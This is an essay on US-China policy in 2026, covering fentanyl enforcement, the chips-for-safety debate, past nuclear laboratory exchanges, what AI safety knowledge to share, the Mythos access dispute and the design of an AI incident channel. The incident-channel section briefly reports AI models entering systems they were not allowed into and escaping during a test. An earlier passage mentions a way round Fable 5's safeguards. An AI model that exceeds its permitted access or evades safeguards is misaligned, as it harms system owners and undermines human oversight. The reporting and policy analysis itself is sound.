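Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, tested the purity evidence region by region. Purity doubled between July 2022 and September 2023, yet deaths fell by 45% in the Midwest, 20% in the Northeast and 15% in the South, and rose slightly only in the West. Deaths fell in every region when purity later fell, but over the whole period they tracked consumer price inflation more closely than purity. These findings cast more doubt on the purity data than on the idea of a shortage. The DEA had told its staff in 2023 and 2024 to concentrate on large wholesale samples, which tend to be purer, and Dasgupta and colleagues had only one national purity series to compare with each region's deaths. Their study does not explain the Reddit complaints or the fall in seizures.

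Even if there was a shortage, the deal at Woodside may have prolonged it but did not start it. Deaths began to fall and users began to complain in mid-2023, while China's official cooperation was still suspended and the institute was still on the blacklist. American prosecutors charged three Chinese chemical companies that June, which may have frightened other sellers, though nobody has shown that it did. Better treatment and a shrinking number of new users could also account for part of the decline in deaths.

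There is less evidence of prosecutions. In November 2024 American prosecutors indicted a Chinese company, Hubei Aoks, and said that Chinese police had told them of arrests and the company's dissolution. Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a Chinese court convicted two men of trafficking precursors abroad, three years after the DEA supplied information. It also describes a joint case with the FBI in which Chinese police arrested 21 people, but those suspects dealt in chemicals for synthetic cannabis. The "dozens" of arrests in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) concern new psychoactive substances and precursors in general, so they are weak evidence of action against fentanyl.

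Nearly all the figures on Chinese enforcement come from the Chinese government, and arrests are a poor measure when nobody knows how many traffickers there are. American indictments have named dozens of Chinese citizens and companies, but these accusations are rarely tested at trial because most of the accused stay in China. Liu wants Congress to ask instead for evidence of refused export licences, customs seizures, closed companies and blocked payments. The State Department called Chinese enforcement "uneven and opaque" in 2025.

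By late 2026 both presidents described the cooperation as a success. DEA's *U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration and the People's Republic of China* (2026) reports a three-day meeting of drug officials in Colorado that February, the group's first since November 2024. In September Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026) counted 18 chemicals that need permits for export to North America. According to Xinhua, Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation could go deeper "based on respect, fairness, and reciprocity", wording that leaves him room to ask for something in return later. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) reported that the Shenzhen meeting did not change tariffs.

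### Insulation, and help from other countries

Insulation appeals to negotiators who think both sides would continue a project if it were kept separate from their other disputes. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, the head of the Russian space agency threatened to end cooperation on the International Space Station. NASA kept working with the agency, and that July the two agreed to fly each other's astronauts. Russia later committed to the station until 2028. The American side provided most of the electricity and the Russian side provided the engines that keep the station in orbit, so neither could leave abruptly without endangering its own crew.

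US-China cooperation rarely has mechanisms like that to sustain it. In 2021 Wang Yi rejected insulating climate cooperation from other disputes, with his remark about the oasis and the desert. The counternarcotics working group, however, still met in Washington at the end of July 2024, two weeks after China halted the nuclear arms control talks over Taiwan. Then in 2025 the United States itself tied narcotics to tariffs. Insulation has Chinese supporters too. Zha, a professor at Peking University, argues that cooperation on these drugs should stay steady whatever else happens between the two countries.

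Other countries may be able to replace part of what China provides, or give China a reason to act that doesn't look like obedience to Washington. Narcotics control is an example of the second. In 2022, at American request, the UN's drug commission put three fentanyl precursors under international control, and in 2024 it added two more. China took about two and a half years to control the first three and about fifteen months to control the other two. The UN could not make Beijing act quickly, but its agreed list allowed Chinese officials to present each step as a treaty duty. In 2025 the DEA found that Chinese suppliers had become "wary" of selling these chemicals abroad, and linked this to China's compliance with the UN rules.

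Replacing China's cooperation with another country's is harder for drugs. India also supplies precursors, so tighter Indian controls would help, but Indian officials cannot inspect a Chinese chemical plant. The same limit would apply to AI. Washington can develop tests for dangerous models with Britain or Japan, but only China can require Chinese companies to use them.

### Chips for safety

According to American accounts, the Chinese delegation in Geneva wanted Washington to lift its export controls. However, no Chinese government document offers specific safety measures in exchange for specific chips. The idea is better known from Americans who reject it. Singer thinks Washington should turn down any such exchange in 2026 too. MacCarthy and Schonander say the United States should not even consider giving China more powerful chips in return for limits on China's open models.

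They favour parallel action, in which neither side's measures depend on the other's. If Beijing adopted a safety measure only to get chips, it could drop the measure once the chips arrived. McGuire also objects to such a trade, but because he wants to keep the largest possible American lead and thinks the chip controls are necessary for it.

The invented example supports the same conclusion, even for someone who doubts that the controls work well. Washington would probably lose more from a chip concession than the 3 in the example, and the concession would be much harder to reverse than the police institute's removal from the blacklist. The Commerce Department can stop new sales, but it cannot recover chips already running in a Chinese data centre. Beijing would also be likely to make a second demand, because chipmakers release a better product every year or two, and the old concession loses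 its value to Beijing each time. In return, Washington would receive promises about testing and restraint that it currently has no good way to check.

American officials have weakened their own position, though, by easing controls on some AI chips during the trade truce with China. Chinese negotiators now know that the controls are negotiable, and they can reasonably ask why chips can be part of a deal on minerals and tariffs but not one on safety. American negotiators can no longer convincingly say that they never trade security controls. A better answer is that safety work is in China's own interest and that nobody can verify the promises a chips-for-safety deal would depend on.

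In the Chinese view, the controls undermine safety cooperation. Xiao argues that talks need a minimum of mutual confidence, but this is hard to test, and the meetings in New York and Shenzhen went ahead despite new American measures. A more practical argument is that a laboratory with few advanced chips may use nearly all of them to build better models, leaving few for safety tests. Another is that Chinese researchers may avoid American colleagues if contact could bring their institute under sanctions.

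This kind of argument is sometimes right. In the case of the narcotics laboratory, Washington had sanctioned the people whose technical help it was asking for. Something similar could happen in AI. In March 2025 the Commerce Department blacklisted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, citing work with defence uses, a year after the academy had helped host an international meeting of scientists on AI safety. If a sanction prevents a specific laboratory from taking part in joint tests, American officials could consider a licence limited to that work. They would have to accept that the laboratory could use the same computers to train models. The argument does not justify general access to advanced chips, which would be a concession in exchange for cooperation.

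MacCarthy and Schonander add a condition for their own side, that American negotiators should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, which is the purpose of export controls. If they did, Beijing would be right to treat every American safety proposal as another export control and to ask for something in return.

### When each response has worked

There are few cases, and summits and tariffs often coincided with the response, which makes its effect hard to isolate. The conditions in the table are therefore the best interpretation of limited evidence.

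| Response | It has worked when | It is failing when |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The other side also loses by staying away, as with climate | The harm at home keeps growing and the other side seems comfortable |
| Pay | The concession was cheap, reversible and removed an obstacle to the work itself, as with the police institute | A new demand arrives before the promised work begins |
| Threaten a cost | The other side could end the cost by taking specific steps, as in November 2025 | It retaliates, or it issues new rules that nobody enforces |
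| Insulate | Each side needed the other's part of the work every day, as on the space station | Working meetings wait for unrelated disputes to end |
| Turn to other countries | They agreed on a specific act that the other side was bound to perform, as with the UN's list of precursors | The other side accepts the rule and keeps postponing it |

A government that makes the concession demanded should set a date for the first result and decide beforehand what it will withdraw if nothing arrives. A government that refuses should keep a working-level contact in place so that the other side can return without asking for a new summit. A government that makes a threat should state what would end it, and must be willing to honour those terms. Washington did so in November 2025, when it halved the fentanyl tariff after China agreed to restrict chemicals used to make the drug. If Washington had kept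 the full tariff, Beijing would have had little reason to believe its next offer.

The AI talks have produced so little that neither government would currently lose much by refusing a demand and letting the other walk out, and a large concession to keep the talks going would achieve almost nothing. That would change if companies and officials came to depend on the incident channel, because a threat to stop answering it would then put both countries at risk.

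## Deciding what safety knowledge to share

Even if Washington never eases chip export controls in exchange for cooperation on safety, sharing safety research can give China useful technology. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product, and a government that trusts its AI systems may use them for more dangerous tasks. But a rival's badly controlled system is dangerous to Americans too. American officials first faced this choice in the 1960s, when they considered whether to tell the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

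### Coded locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. It blocks part of the firing system until someone enters the right code, which makes it harder for a thief or a rebellious officer to set the weapon off. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962.

He had reason to want them on Soviet weapons too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, discussed the locks in a public speech, partly for Moscow's benefit. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union and credits earlier contact between the two countries' experts. Sharing was also easier because Americans could explain the basic idea without revealing how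 their warheads worked.

China asked for the same help in the early 1980s. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, says that Chinese specialists raised it with Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, when he visited their test site at Lop Nur. Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials said the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. That was a weak reason, because the treaty mainly forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear-weapon state.

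The question came up again in 1994, when Hecker was director of Los Alamos. His laboratory told the Energy Department that China seemed to rely on strict handling rules rather than safe design. An accidental blast at one point in a Chinese weapon's explosives might therefore have set off a nuclear explosion. China's weapons scientists wanted to work on safety, and Hecker recommended it, but the State Department limited cooperation to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Los Alamos thought Russia might already have helped China with the locks by then.

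RAND says that a lack of earlier contact impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan on the locks. Hecker's account suggests that this is at most part of the explanation for China. By 1994 the two countries' weapons scientists had known each other for over a decade, and the Chinese had asked for help. But the scientists lacked permission from Washington, where most officials worried about espionage and about China's possible links to the nuclear and missile programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Fitting a modern lock to a Chinese warhead would also have meant discussing the warhead's design, which is much more sensitive than explaining the idea behind the lock.

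RAND reports that American officials feared better control over launches would encourage Pakistan's government to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness. A lock makes theft less dangerous, but it may also make a government more comfortable keeping weapons ready to fire.

### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

Contact between the weapons laboratories grew out of visits by physicists. In June 1988 Yang Fujia, a professor in Shanghai, brought five scientists from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, to Los Alamos. Two years later John Hopkins, who led the weapons programme at Los Alamos, visited Lop Nur with four other Americans, three of whom had ties to US intelligence analysis.

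The State Department approved an official exchange programme in 1994. Hecker had wanted to begin with basic science, which he considers the best way to build trust. Instead, officials from six government bodies supervised the programme and kept it to a short list of subjects:

- protecting nuclear material and keeping account of it;
- checking compliance with arms control agreements;
- joint monitoring technology;
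- export control;
- energy and the environment.

Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week at a Beijing institute showing Chinese officials a complete system for guarding nuclear material.

That year the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. In October it widened the inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995, a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced American submarine-launched warhead. The Cox Report concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons.

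In March 1999 the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the laboratory. Prosecutors accused Lee of moving restricted files to an easily accessible computer but never charged him with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker still calls Lee's security violations "egregious". China cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories, and Congress and US agencies strongly discouraged further contact.

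Later reviews supported part of the charge. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah told the director of central intelligence that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying and had probably used it to speed up its own work. But the panel thought China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and saw no sign yet of its use in China's deployed forces. It also warned against ending scientific contacts. Scholars at Stanford University were harsher on the Cox Report, finding some important facts wrong and a number of its conclusions "unwarranted". In 2000 the New York Times admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

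None of this shows that secrets leaked through the exchanges. The informant came forward a year before the first joint workshops, so the official programme cannot have been the source. The earlier visits are harder to rule out, but Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations against Los Alamos in almost thirty years.

China and the Bush administration tried to restart the exchanges from late 2003. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Cox Report had humiliated China's weapons scientists, because even some of their relatives and friends came to believe the scientists had copied their work. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Qian was setting a condition for cooperation, but he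 was not using cooperation as leverage, because the condition concerned only the cooperation itself.

American help continued at civilian sites. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for example, the two governments improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material. But the United States lost its insight into China's weapons laboratories, which continued working with Russian laboratories, as they had since the early 1990s. China modernised its weapons research and may now have about 600 warheads. Ending the exchanges did not stop China's arsenal from growing, and nobody can say whether continuing them would have slowed or helped that growth.

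Hecker helped to create the programme, so he has a stake in this argument. He thinks the Chinese visitors cared less about particular designs than about how American laboratories trained people and did science. He offers this as an answer to the charge of theft, but it also gives sceptics their best argument, because knowing how to run a good laboratory stays useful for longer than a stolen drawing and is hard to classify as secret. A Chinese AI company might likewise learn more from how an American one organises its testing than from any single test. But shutting out visitors in the 1990s would not have kept such knowledge from China, because Chinese scientists were also bringing it home from American universities.

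### Airliners and power reactors

Foreign help with civil aviation and nuclear power went much better. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies how international cooperation has affected China's handling of risky technologies. He told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his work, that China had achieved "a remarkable safety record" in both fields. American regulators pointed to China as a model when they were trying to help India improve its aviation safety.

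Ding's early findings suggest several conditions for this kind of cooperation. One is that the companies share a reputation, as airlines do when one airline's crash makes people distrust the others. This gives their international associations a strong reason to help the weakest members. After the Chernobyl disaster, for instance, reactor operators formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

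Companies also need to compare their safety records in private, because a badly run plant is more likely to submit its figures if only other operators will see them. Finally, staff have to report mistakes. In China, fear of punishment was one of the main obstacles to this. Ding's interviews suggest that regulators overcame it by punishing people more for failing to report, instead of protecting people who do report, which is the approach American aviation takes.

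The secrecy that encourages companies to share data also makes Ding's explanation hard to check. China's record also has gaps. Its airlines had no fatal airliner crash between August 2010 and March 2022, when a China Eastern jet crashed, killing all 132 people aboard. Three years later, the government had not published a full report on the cause.

Hecker credits collaboration with the United States for China's modern system of nuclear power regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept working with its Chinese counterpart even after the Cox Report. The American company Westinghouse also supplied reactor designs, and Pan describes a plant in Shandong where China is building its own version beside the originals. Pan thinks both countries gained from such exchanges. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that China's nuclear industry grew largely by acquiring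 foreign technology, legally and illegally, and that it expanded too fast for its regulators to keep up.

Both accounts could be true. Foreign help probably made Chinese reactors safer and China a stronger competitor, and China is now building about as much reactor capacity as the rest of the world combined. Westinghouse had a commercial reason to risk strengthening a competitor, and operators everywhere had reason to fear that another Chernobyl would hurt the whole industry's reputation. The weapons laboratories had no customers to gain in China and shared no such reputation with their Chinese counterparts.

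AI has something in common with both. A disaster involving one company's model could lead to strict rules for every AI company, so companies in both countries have a reason to help each other. But these companies are also commercial rivals, and armed forces want their technology. Ding also points out that new safety bodies have tended to follow disasters that killed many people.

### Which AI safety knowledge is risky to share

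RAND and the Carnegie Endowment's Singer disagree about how much technical knowledge the United States should share. RAND thinks avoiding technical cooperation may be safer and prefers to discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. Singer would also discuss how to test models and organise red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The table combines their advice with that of MacCarthy and Schonander. Its last column is a suggested starting point for negotiators.

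| Knowledge | Published advice | How it could help a rival | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident reporting and risk management procedures | RAND: lower risk than technical work | Could give a government confidence to use AI more widely | Share |
| General evaluation methods | Singer: share good practice | Helps a developer measure a dangerous ability | Share the design of tests |
| Specific dangerous test questions | Singer: withhold sensitive prompts and dual-use biology | A developer can train a model on them | Withhold |
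| Safeguards | MacCarthy and Schonander: discuss them; RAND: some also add capability | May help an attacker get around them, or a company sell a stronger model | Share principles, withhold details |
| Model access | MacCarthy and Schonander: keep it off the agenda | The rival can use the model directly or copy its abilities | Withhold |

Knowledge about how to run accident reporting is the easiest to share, because a description of a reporting system reveals little, unlike a report on a particular accident. RAND notes that the United States could learn from China in this area, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

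Testing is harder to classify, because a test can also be used to train a model. Suppose an American evaluation gives a model a faulty program and automatically checks whether the model can break into it. A developer that received the test could run it thousands of times and train the model on its successful attempts, which would make it better at hacking. The test's general design would be less useful to the developer, who would still have to build the programs and the scoring system. Sharing the exact questions can also spoil the test, because a model trained on them may score well without having the general ability.

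Singer's position on testing is more convincing than RAND's because many leading Chinese companies publish their models. Once people have downloaded a dangerous model, the company cannot take it back. If American advice helps a Chinese company find the danger before release, Americans benefit too.

Safeguards show most clearly why safety knowledge can't be cleanly separated from capability knowledge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers that score better. RAND points out that this could teach a model American values or Communist Party ideology. The method has been public for years, so explaining it again would reveal little. Newer research could be more sensitive. RAND says that research on how models work internally, which is mostly done to make AI safer, has in a few cases also led to more efficient designs.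 Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese companies with few advanced chips.

Safeguards also affect which models a company can sell. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, then released Fable 5, a version with protections against dangerous cyber and biology requests. The protections reduced the risk of misuse and let the company sell a very capable model. A Chinese company with equally good safeguards could do the same, which would help it compete. American officials may still prefer this to a Chinese company releasing such a model without safeguards.

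Withholding knowledge may also only delay China, since its researchers will probably make many of the same discoveries. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. Before sharing something, officials should therefore ask whether it is already public and whether a developer could use it directly in training. If the answer to both is no, they should consider whether a safer Chinese system would reduce the danger to Americans more than it would help China compete.

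### The dispute over Mythos

The argument about model access became practical in 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their systems. By July the programme, Project Glasswing, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but it included no Chinese organisations.

At an unofficial meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, and the company refused. The request alarmed the White House National Security Council, according to *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, Telecomlive's summary of a New York Times report. American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. If so, the Chinese government was trying out a request it did not want to make itself. The request may have been an attempt to obtain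 a weapon, but it could also have reflected real worry. Stan (2026) writes in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that China promotes open AI in public but privately fears this closed model.

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

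The government's reasons are in dispute. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said a demonstration of the method had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had discovered the method. Semafor, as summarised by the news site AInauten, reported another motive: the White House feared that a group linked to China might have gained access to Mythos. The White House did not confirm this, and Anthropic said officials had not raised China in their discussions with the company.

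Dozens of security experts asked the government to lift the order, writing in an open letter that it had "taken the best models away" from defenders, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest 'dangerous' US government ban on Anthropic's most powerful models* (2026). There was good evidence that Mythos was useful to defenders. An American official said it had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems within hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

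On 26 June, the government let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, but in mid-July MacCarthy and Schonander reported that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American users.

During the shutdown, Beijing's 360 Security and Tokyo's Sakana AI launched models that they presented as alternatives to Mythos (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. The companies' claims do not show that their models are as good as Mythos, but they suggest that any advantage from withholding it may be brief.

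Part of the argument in the experts' letter also applies to Chinese defenders, who use much of the same software, though the experts were not asking for Chinese access. But defenders and attackers search for flaws in the same way, so Anthropic could not be sure what a Chinese user would do with the results. Access would also help with distillation, the subject of the American accusations that September. Anthropic's refusal was therefore reasonable, even if the request was sincere.

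American companies can share the repairs instead of the model. When they fix a flaw in open-source software, Chinese users are protected once they install the new version. Software made and used mainly in China is harder to protect, because the members of Project Glasswing have little reason to examine it. If an American company found a serious flaw in such software, it could tell the manufacturer. But since 2021 Chinese rules have required manufacturers to report such flaws to the industry ministry within two days, so Chinese intelligence might learn of a flaw before most users had installed the repair. The American company would also have to check that nobody outside China was running the same code.

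## Building an incident channel that will be answered

After a serious AI accident, the American and Chinese governments might have only hours to decide whom to contact. They would depend on the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up. The two countries have had emergency lines since 1998, but in several crises the Chinese side did not answer them.

### The military lines and the days that tested them

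In January 1998 the two defence chiefs signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, the basis of the maritime safety meetings that China cancelled in 2022. It committed officers to regular talks about avoiding accidents, but did not create a phone line for use during one. A direct line between the presidents was set up that spring. A year later American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, by mistake according to Washington, and killed three people. President Clinton tried to phone President Jiang Zemin, who did not take the call for almost a week. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, cite the episode as part of the "patchy track record" of direct lines between the two countries.

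On 1 April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter about 110 km from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan with 24 people aboard. American officials spent hours trying to reach their Chinese counterparts. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, later said it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone when very difficult issues arose. China held the crew for 11 days, until Washington sent a negotiated letter of regret. The 1998 agreement helped only afterwards, when officials held a special meeting under it in Guam about avoiding another collision.

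The defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008 and added procedures for using it in a crisis in 2015. Officials usually arrange the calls beforehand, so the link works more like a secure conference line than an alarm. Kurt Campbell, who co-wrote the 2019 essay against linkage, said in 2021 that the couple of times Washington had tried the hotlines, they rang for hours in an empty room.

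On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry said five days later that the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation. The United States had itself postponed Blinken's visit to Beijing the day before the shooting.

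Some calls are answered. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, learned of intelligence that China feared an American attack. He called General Li Zuocheng to say that none was coming, and called again in January 2021 after rioters stormed the US Capitol. Li took both calls, and both times he had good reason to want to hear from Milley.

Senior military contact resumed after the Woodside summit, when Milley's successor spoke to Li's successor by video on 21 December 2023. The defence ministers spoke the following April. The Pentagon reported in 2024 that Chinese pilots had made fewer dangerous approaches to American aircraft since late 2023, though Xi may have ordered both the renewed contact and the safer flying. These conversations were all scheduled, so they give little indication of whether anyone would answer an unexpected call. Even scheduled talks remained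 fragile. In November 2024, China's defence minister refused to meet Austin in Laos after another American arms sale to Taiwan.

The two militaries are still trying to improve their lines of communication. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that officers met there on 2 and 3 November 2026 and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but a signing remains unconfirmed. Washington may be responsible for the delay. According to the Russian magazine Profile, the South China Morning Post in mid-November attributed the slow pace to divisions within the US administration.

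### Three explanations for the silence

American officials tend to see an unanswered call as pressure. China knows that Washington worries about accidental war, so refusing to talk is an easy way to make Americans anxious and perhaps more careful about Taiwan. The cancellations of August 2022 fit this explanation well, as do the refusals of February 2023 and November 2024, which China linked to American actions. The Belgrade and Hainan incidents fit less well. In 1999, Jiang's diplomats could have demanded over the phone any concession that his silence brought.

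China objects that a hotline makes it safer for the United States to take risks. If a call can calm both sides after a near miss, American ships and aircraft can keep operating close to China. American officials say their Chinese counterparts have compared such lines to seat belts that encourage drivers to speed. In June 2023, a day after a Chinese warship cut across the bow of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait, Defence Minister Li Shangfu said the best way to prevent such incidents was for foreign forces to stay away.

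This objection is probably sincere, since China would gain from fewer American patrols whether or not it had a hotline. It helps explain why Beijing prefers scheduled meetings to a line that works at any hour. But China agreed to the arrangements of 1998, 2008 and 2015 while the patrols continued, so the objection cannot be absolute. It also does not apply to Belgrade, which is thousands of kilometres from any American patrol near China.

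Another explanation for unanswered calls is how China's military is organised. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and the defence minister conducts diplomacy but commands no troops. It is safer for an officer not to answer a call, because his leaders may soon adopt a different position from the one he gives. The two sides have also disagreed about who should talk to whom. In 2021 Austin asked to speak to a vice-chairman of the commission, but China offered its defence minister, who ranked lower.

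The length of a silence helps to distinguish these explanations. In 1999 and 2001 China's leaders needed hours or days to establish what had happened and agree on a response. The 16 months of silence after August 2022 were too long to be explained by officials waiting for instructions. Missing authority therefore best explains silence in the first hours of a crisis, and deliberate pressure explains the long refusals. Designers of an AI channel can reduce the authority problem by deciding in advance what a duty officer may say, but they can't make a government talk once its leaders have decided not to.

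The seat-belt objection is weaker for AI accidents than for American patrols, because a warning that a model has escaped during a test could protect Chinese computers. In two publicly known cases, the models belonged to an American company, OpenAI. One was the intrusion at Hugging Face. In the other, EconoTimes reported, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had in June entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were not open to the public. If such cases are typical, many of the early warnings would go from Washington to Beijing. That would give China a reason to answer, but American officials would have to be willing to admit an embarrassing accident at an American company.

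### What the governments have said about the AI channel

In September Bessent proposed a system for notifying the other side of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but Lim and Kok note that he did not explain how it would work. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS told them that the two countries would only need to accept that they share vulnerabilities, and would not have to trust each other first. He thought the system would mainly help them clarify facts and intentions before either side miscalculated.

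In November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for each government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes. That is narrower than his September proposal in one respect. If criminals use a Chinese model to attack American hospitals, the September wording covers the attack, whoever reports it. Under the November wording, the warning should come from China, whose government may not know about the attack.

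Neither government has said who would staff the channel, how serious an incident has to be to warrant an alert, or what the recipient should do after receiving one. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The Shenzhen summit does not seem to have settled any of this. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". He was talking about AI safety in general and said nothing specific about the channel. As of 5 December, neither government had announced that the channel was working.

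American politics also limits what the channel could become. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). A line between two duty desks should be acceptable to him, but an international office with power to investigate companies would not be.

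### Deciding what counts as an incident

The channel's designers could define an incident by its cause or its effects. A definition by cause would cover accidents and attacks in which an AI model played a major part. This would keep the channel focused on AI, but investigators may need days to establish that a model was involved, and the warning would then come too late. A definition by effects would cover events that endanger lives, disable essential services or seem likely to spread to the other country. Officials can usually judge these effects within hours, and would then need only a reasonable suspicion that AI was involved to send a warning.

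The threshold also has to be low enough for people to use the channel regularly. The Australian case would fall below a threshold based on serious harm, because OpenAI found no evidence that individual records had been accessed. Yet a Chinese official who learned that an American model had entered a Chinese government system would want to know whether it was an accident. Two classes of message would deal with this, urgent ones for danger to life or essential services and routine ones for unauthorised entry into the other country's systems and similar events. Routine messages would also give both desks practice.

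The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted within five months of Chernobyl in 1986, offers useful wording for an AI agreement. It covers accidents whose radiation could affect another country's safety, and requires governments to report their time, place and nature. China and the United States are both parties. The convention lets each government decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and an AI agreement would probably need a similar exception for military systems.

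Definitions don't help if the government never hears about the accident. Lim and Kok point out that the September plans gave private companies no role. Each government would need to give its leading developers and cloud companies the number of its own duty desk.

### Who holds the line, and how to know it is them

The Treasury and He Lifeng's office are the obvious candidates to run the channel because they negotiated it. In May, Fudan University also saw an advantage in using the trade teams, which it described as a relatively frequent and stable channel. But trade negotiators do not normally read computer logs or handle incidents overnight.

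Cybersecurity agencies are better at handling the facts of an incident. The candidates are the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response centre. Neither can say with authority whether its government ordered an attack, so diplomats or security officials close to the president would have to answer that. The State Department has done this kind of work since 1988, when it opened a round-the-clock watch centre to exchange messages with Moscow about missiles and arms control.

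The best arrangement is probably two desks in each country that receive the same messages, one for technical facts and one for political intentions. The desks might send contradictory replies, but the technical desk can tell the other side which servers to block while the political desk is still waiting for instructions. Bessent and He would be most useful beforehand, by signing the rules that let duty officers reply without asking them.

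An ordinary telephone is a poor choice for the first message, because criminals can use AI to imitate an official's voice. The original Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963 carried text. Each government supplied the keys for coding its own messages and delivered them through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its secret methods. Washington and Beijing could similarly exchange electronic keys in person, and number every message. A duty officer who received an alarming message would confirm it through a second line agreed in advance. These precautions would prove who sent a message, but not that its contents were true.

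Text also lets each side write in its own language and have its own translators read the reply, and it leaves a record if they later disagree about what someone said. A call is better once senior officials need to ask questions.

### How fast, how much and how often

Most of the trouble on the military lines came from expecting a single reply to cover everything, from confirming that a message had arrived to explaining what had happened. Confirming receipt is much easier than giving an explanation. The table gives suggested deadlines for an urgent message.

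| Reply | Who can send it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The message has arrived | The computer system | Immediately |
| A person has read it, and this is her name | Duty officer | 30 minutes |
| What we know so far, even if that is nothing | Duty officer, using approved wording | 4 hours |
| An answer to your requests | Senior official | 24 hours |

Short deadlines help the country under attack but increase the risk of error, because investigators often get the culprit wrong in the first hours of a cyberattack. The four-hour reply should separate facts from guesses and give the time of the next message. Even "We have no information yet and will write again at 14:00" is useful, because it shows that the other government is still talking.

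The sender should have to say what is affected, when the incident began, whether it is continuing, and how the recipient can protect itself. For a cyberattack, that would include the addresses of the servers involved and digital fingerprints of the malicious files. Governments would insist on withholding intelligence sources, the model itself, details of unrepaired flaws, and the identity of a company's customers. These exceptions would let governments hide a lot, but a stricter rule would probably produce fewer warnings.

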